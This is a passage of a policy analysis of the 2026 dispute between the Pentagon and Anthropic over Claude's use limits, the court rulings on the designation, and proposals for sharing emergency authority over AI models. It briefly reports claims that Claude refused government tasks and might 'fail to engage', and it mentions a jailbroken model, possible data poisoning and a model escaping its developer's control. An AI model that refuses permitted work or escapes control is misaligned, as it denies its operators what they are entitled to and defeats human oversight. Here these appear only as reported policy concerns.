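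Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### What a designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's technology out of its purchases. Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts.

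| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
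| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25) |

Both statutes require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first. Hegseth skipped that step by citing an urgent national security interest, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

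The designation affects other companies through their defence contracts. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. An aircraft maker could still use Claude to plan its airline sales, but not to write software for a Pentagon contract. Hegseth's announcement would have stopped the company from buying Claude at all, and Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

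Even the narrower ban is hard to follow, because another company's product may contain Claude or code that Claude helped write. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses, and to check carefully what they certify to customers. Some of the damage went beyond defence, with one Anthropic partner switching to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

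### Two courts

Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that they had not given it a hearing before acting. She also found that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary that section 3252 describes.

Much of her reasoning came from the Pentagon's own records. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court he first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued that a future version might be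 "poisoned". On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is difficult to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the Pentagon's needs during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

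Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage".

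ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two statutes define the risk differently. The two courts' views on the First Amendment are harder to reconcile. Lin thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while Katsas thought it had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

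The majority's reading could cover many suppliers, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Frazier (2026) made a similar argument from the law's legislative history in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*.

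Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* predicted that the full court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20. Lin's permanent injunction also stands, but it does not help contractors with the section 4713 ban, since the government needed to win only once (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

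### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's position is that elected leaders and the officials under them decide how to fight, within the law. Joel Thayer, an attorney at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael told the court, for example, that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Having to call would be a serious weakness in combat, although Lin treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions.

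Anthropic answered that it knew how its models fail and was not second-guessing military operations. Its lawyer told the appeals judges in May that a department unhappy with the product can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing another supplier, because commanders need to know what a tool will do, but a weaker case for the designation. Contractors' products would still contain Claude if the Pentagon only stopped buying it directly, so it does need some control over what contractors use. But it could have written a ban into the contracts for its most sensitive systems, and Lin found no record of which milder measures it had considered.

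Anthropic's argument also has a weakness. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should fix it. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute because the company can change them. Until Congress acts, however, "all lawful uses" includes anything lawmakers did not foresee.

OpenAI's contracts complicate the Pentagon's argument. The company said in July that they prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon gave up nothing if those terms only repeat existing law, but if they go further, it accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused from Anthropic.

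### Divisions on the security side

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's February order quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, took Anthropic's models off its shared AI service the same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on March 2 that his department was ending all use of them.

Then Anthropic announced Mythos, and some of the same officials wanted access. On April 17 Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Amodei to discuss using the model in government. Around that time the White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use it, and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was already using it. Lin's March injunction had suspended Trump's order, so the agencies were probably not violating it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported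 that the White House was still considering executive action to let them get around the ban.

The White House cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The plan would have put the Pentagon in charge of testing Anthropic's models while it was in a court fight with the company. Some Pentagon officials still insisted that Anthropic might abandon the military when it was needed, while others in the administration wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools, Axios reported in April.

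By late summer, Trump had told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, Gold noted. But in early September, Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction covers only Pentagon contracts. The civilian cut-offs that Lin reviewed resulted from Trump's order, not from a failure to agree on a similar clause, and the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from civilian agencies. A developer can therefore keep its limits on use in a civilian contract even if it loses defence work because of them. It would lose that option with any civilian agency that adopted the Pentagon's wording.

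### Export controls as discipline

In October, Michael connected the two disputes. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes Michael's interview with The Information the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

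Michael also repeated the claim, which Anthropic disputes, that the company had refused to pull back a jailbroken model in June. He said the model was under export controls within two hours. Kessler, the head of BIS, had put more weight on the risk that the model would spread. Neither export provision Commerce cited lists a company's unwillingness to cooperate as a reason for a control, so Michael's remarks could help a developer challenge a future order in court.

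Michael wrote the memo against Anthropic, and he is now responsible for the system through which developers report breaches and jailbreaks. A company might hesitate to send him early warnings because he has publicly endorsed using export controls against companies that do not cooperate.

### One model for every agency

| Agency | What it requires | Legal tool | Penalty | Could one model meet this and the other demands? |
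|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's export office (BIS) | Safeguards that keep hacking skills from foreign adversaries | Licence requirement, imposed by letter | Loss of foreign sales; civil and criminal penalties for violations | Only if the safeguards relax for approved users |
| Commerce's testers (CAISI) | Early access, often with safeguards removed | Voluntary agreement | None of its own | Yes, with a separate copy for testing |
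| NSA | Early access for classified tests, and models for its own work | Voluntary framework and contracts | None of its own | Yes, if its version allows hacking tasks |
| Pentagon leadership | Any lawful use, with no supplier limits | Contract clause; supply-chain-risk designation | Exclusion from defence work, including contractors' work | Not while the developer keeps its own limits on military use |

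No single version of a model could meet all these demands, but several versions of it could meet most of them. Claude Gov was an early attempt at this approach. Its monitoring system scores risky prompts but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Agencies might want such a version to avoid refusals. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

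A separate version of a model does not settle who decides how the military may use it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over Claude Gov itself, and over a limit that existed only in the contract because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it there. The designation also applies to the company, so a new model without the disputed limits would not automatically end the designation.

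The Pentagon's worry about updates also remains. Each new Claude model completely replaces the old one. The department tests it before use, but testers can try only a limited number of situations and could miss a hidden flaw. That is true of every supplier's models, however, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

A version with fewer safeguards also worries export-control officials. It adds little to the danger of stolen weights, since a thief can strip out safeguards anyway. It adds more to the danger of an outsider getting hold of a login, as happened with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic promised Commerce in June that it would report malicious activity involving its models, but it can't do that when it can't see the prompts. The agency running the model would have to monitor its own users, including contractors,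 and report misuse itself.

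## Proposals for sharing authority between the agencies

The closest precedent for dividing this authority is the 1990s dispute over exporting encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The State Department then licensed strong encryption as a munition, and the NSA advised on which products could leave the country. The NSA feared that foreign governments and criminals would adopt American encryption it could not break. Approval depended largely on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as the 40-bit keys that the government generally allowed in exported mass-market software.

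Software companies replied that foreign rivals already sold strong encryption, so the rules drove customers away without keeping anything secret. Some shipped the weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two, which left Americans less protected as well. Commerce, which promotes exports, was more sympathetic to these arguments than the NSA.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Pentagon, including the NSA, could still review licence applications, and Clinton gave the Justice Department a vote too. He also declared that evidence about foreign competitors' products was too sensitive for public disclosure or court review. House members asked Lutnick for the same kind of evidence in their June 2026 letter.

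Daniel Bernstein sued over the licence requirement for publishing an encryption program he had written, and in 1996 a district court agreed that software could be protected speech. An appeals court did not extend the idea to object code, the form that computers run, and the case never became binding precedent (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). In January 2000 Commerce let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers outside embargoed countries after a single technical review. Exporters still send some filings to both BIS and an NSA office.

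The 1996 arrangement let a civilian department decide and gave the NSA a chance to object, and several proposals for AI would do roughly the same. But encryption was a published method that programmers in any country could write again, so export rules could only slow its spread. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, so control is more effective, but mistakes do more harm. Refusing an encryption licence lost a company a sale, whereas the June order took away tools that people were already using, including people at the NSA. The encryption comparison fits open-weight models better. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

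### Six designs

Legislators, think tanks and Anthropic have proposed ways to divide authority over AI models, and the intelligence agencies already have part of that authority. The table shows the most complete version of each main design.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency sign-off | Commerce, with Defense, Energy and State | Each department's own view | Up to 30 days under licensing rules; an emergency version would need hours | Departments can appeal up to the president |
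| Published threshold | Commerce, under a public rule | Test results set against public criteria | Quickly, once the rule exists | A published process for contesting or narrowing an order |
| CAISI in law, NSA for classified tests | BIS, acting on CAISI's finding | A written technical finding | About 72 hours | Courts |
| Testing led by intelligence agencies | NSA director or Director of National Intelligence | Classified tests | Possibly within hours | None specified |
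| Emergency order | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | At once | A hearing at Commerce, then a court |
| Court approval | A federal judge | Proof of imminent, large-scale harm | Depends on the judge | A higher court |

The events of June 2026 are a test for each proposal. The NSA lost Mythos 5, allies had no warning, and officials took about a day to go from Amazon's report to an order. A good design would have let the NSA keep Mythos 5 and given allies warning, while still letting officials act within a day if the danger had been real.

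The NSA's access depended more on how Lutnick worded the order than on who signed it. Any design that let officials list permitted users at the start could have preserved the agency's access without nationality checks.

### Sign-off by other departments

The simplest reform would require Commerce, before it acts against a released model, to consult the departments that already review ordinary export licences. Under that rule, the State Department might have warned allies in June, but Hegseth's Pentagon might not have defended the NSA's access. Giving the NSA director a separate vote would help, although the agency also wanted controls.

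Officials could have met the one-day test only by setting a deadline of a few hours and treating silence as consent. Departments consulted that quickly would have known little beyond what Amazon had reported. Requiring departments to sign off works better for general rules, which allow more time for consultation. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Commerce credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing November's 132-page rule on chips and overseas computing.

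### A published threshold

Commerce could replace letters to single companies with a public entry on its export control list. The Harvard Law Review thought this unlikely because the entry for model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce dropped in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) called for public criteria on which abilities trigger a review, what separates a bug that a company can patch from a national emergency, how much notice is given before an order takes effect, and how to appeal. Technical details of the tests could stay secret.

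Allies would have had months of warning because they could read the rule. The NSA might still have lost access, because a licence rule for foreign users creates the same problem of checking nationality, but Anthropic would have had time to prepare. The one-day test is harder to meet because a notice period, though useful in ordinary cases, would delay action in an emergency. The criteria would therefore need an emergency exception, which officials would be tempted to use every time.

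The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a smaller step, in which NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for a "trusted partner", based on what an organisation does. If these criteria had been in force, Commerce could have exempted qualifying organisations on June 12 instead of June 26. Foreign bodies such as the British testers would have benefited only if the criteria covered them.

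Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objected to any government certification of models. He thought its costs would keep start-ups out and that it would give false reassurance, because a drug has fixed chemical properties but a model's behaviour depends on an almost unlimited range of inputs. This argument is stronger against declaring a model safe than against measuring one dangerous skill, as CAISI and the British institute already do.

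### CAISI in law, with the NSA for classified tests

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would establish CAISI by statute. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, and it would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Budd wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA but did not propose a statute. He thought the NSA's expertise was most valuable against foreign theft and attempts to corrupt models with poisoned data.

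The Atlantic Council proposed that CAISI evaluate the models and that BIS restrict a model only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would get the finding within 48 hours, and any resulting order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposed building an independent agency around CAISI, with fixed terms for its leaders, staff on loan from the NSA and its own classified computers. He also suggested graded remedies, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, narrower access and more logging for moderate misuse, temporary restrictions for a dangerous capability with weak safeguards, and an emergency order only for an acute threat.

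With that range of options, officials could have restricted Fable while leaving Mythos 5 with the NSA and other vetted users. Rasser also wanted allies to recognise each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten governments in CAISI's measurement network. Regular contact would make a warning more likely, though he did not propose requiring one.

Rasser's emergency review would take 72 hours, which is too slow for the one-day test. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, so the result would have been due on Sunday. Rasser argued that 72 hours is feasible because the agency would be checking one reported exploit against tests it had already run. For the same reason, a shorter finding under the Atlantic Council's plan might have been possible in a day.

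The Atlantic Council also warned that, under its own plan, companies may tell CAISI less if what they disclose can lead to an order. The thresholds for review should therefore not depend on voluntary disclosures. A director appointed by the Commerce Secretary is also open to the political pressure that has troubled CAISI this year, so the fixed terms Rasser proposes matter more than naming CAISI in a statute.

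### Testing led by intelligence agencies

This design would build on the NSA director's powers under Executive Order 14409, or on the May proposal for a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. If the NSA had controlled the response in June, it would almost certainly have kept its own access, and it could have acted quickly because it had tested Mythos on classified systems. Britain and the other Five Eyes governments might have heard through intelligence channels, but the European Union probably would not have. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the unpublished framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

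Control of testing would not have been enough, however, because Commerce could still have sent its letter. The NSA would need to be able to veto export orders or issue its own. That would let an agency that uses these models for its own operations decide who else may have them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warned that, under the June executive order, the NSA could designate a model through a secret procedure, and the government and a developer could then restrict it to a favoured group indefinitely.

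The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. It wanted the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. These centres take no money from developers, but they depend on the NSA's parent department, the Pentagon, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the Pentagon.

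### An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which would give the Commerce Secretary a limited emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available".

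An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. Congress gets a copy within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
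4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
5. The federal district court in Washington can review a final order. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional one before then.

This design easily passes the one-day test. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users or purposes, which would have let Lutnick exempt the NSA. But the bill requires the Secretary to consult only a new Under Secretary, whom he appoints and can overrule. He doesn't have to ask the NSA, and the bill has no provision for telling allies.

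The bill would have helped Anthropic less than its list of safeguards suggests. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, well past the end of the shutdown, with no ordinary court review. Anthropic's quickest remedy would have been to ask Commerce to lift the order, and Commerce would have had 14 days to answer. If Anthropic had applied at once, the answer would have been due on June 26, the day Lutnick actually began to relax the controls.

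The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could argue that this limit does not cover orders such as June's by citing the same ground as Lutnick's letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. The bill has been in committee since July 23.

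Other bills would give authority to other departments. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory testing. Either bill would add another agency to the many already involved unless Congress also limited Commerce's export powers.

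### Approval by a court

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require Commerce to persuade a judge before it could block a model. The harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators paid by the developer would report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

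Under this draft, Commerce would probably have failed to stop Fable in June, and the NSA and allies would have kept their access. Officials had one company's report and a day's work, while Anthropic could point to other public models with the same skill. If the danger had been real, a judge could have issued an urgent temporary order the same evening, but only if officials had strong evidence ready. Officials might know that a model is dangerous but be unable to predict $1 billion of damage.

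Anthropic, the target of the June order, has an obvious interest in a high bar. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but not the part about the court.

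The same issue has held up a bill in the Senate. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to an agreement when Anthropic objected to giving Commerce a continuing injunction power, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which cited Punchbowl.

### Leaving the executive free to improvise

Officials can make a reasonable case against all these designs. Congress would be writing rules for technology that changes within months, and could set a threshold as badly as the Diffusion Rule did. A list of catastrophes may leave out the one that happens next. The improvised review of GPT-5.6 was quicker than most of the proposed procedures would be.

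The drawback is that nobody can predict how officials will use their powers. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* pointed out that no statute confines those powers to the riskiest uses, so an administration could punish a company whose model it considered "too woke". Improvised decisions can also be careless, as with the June order, which Lutnick had to narrow within two weeks.

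Improvisation may not be reliable in an emergency. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. Rasser noted that Legion LegalTech relied on the doctrine in its suit over the June order, months after the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. Mark and Scher thought that Congress would need to pass a new law before agencies could control model releases, although they worried that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for AI. Because the question is unsettled, the next developer to receive a letter could ask a court to suspend it while the danger is still present.
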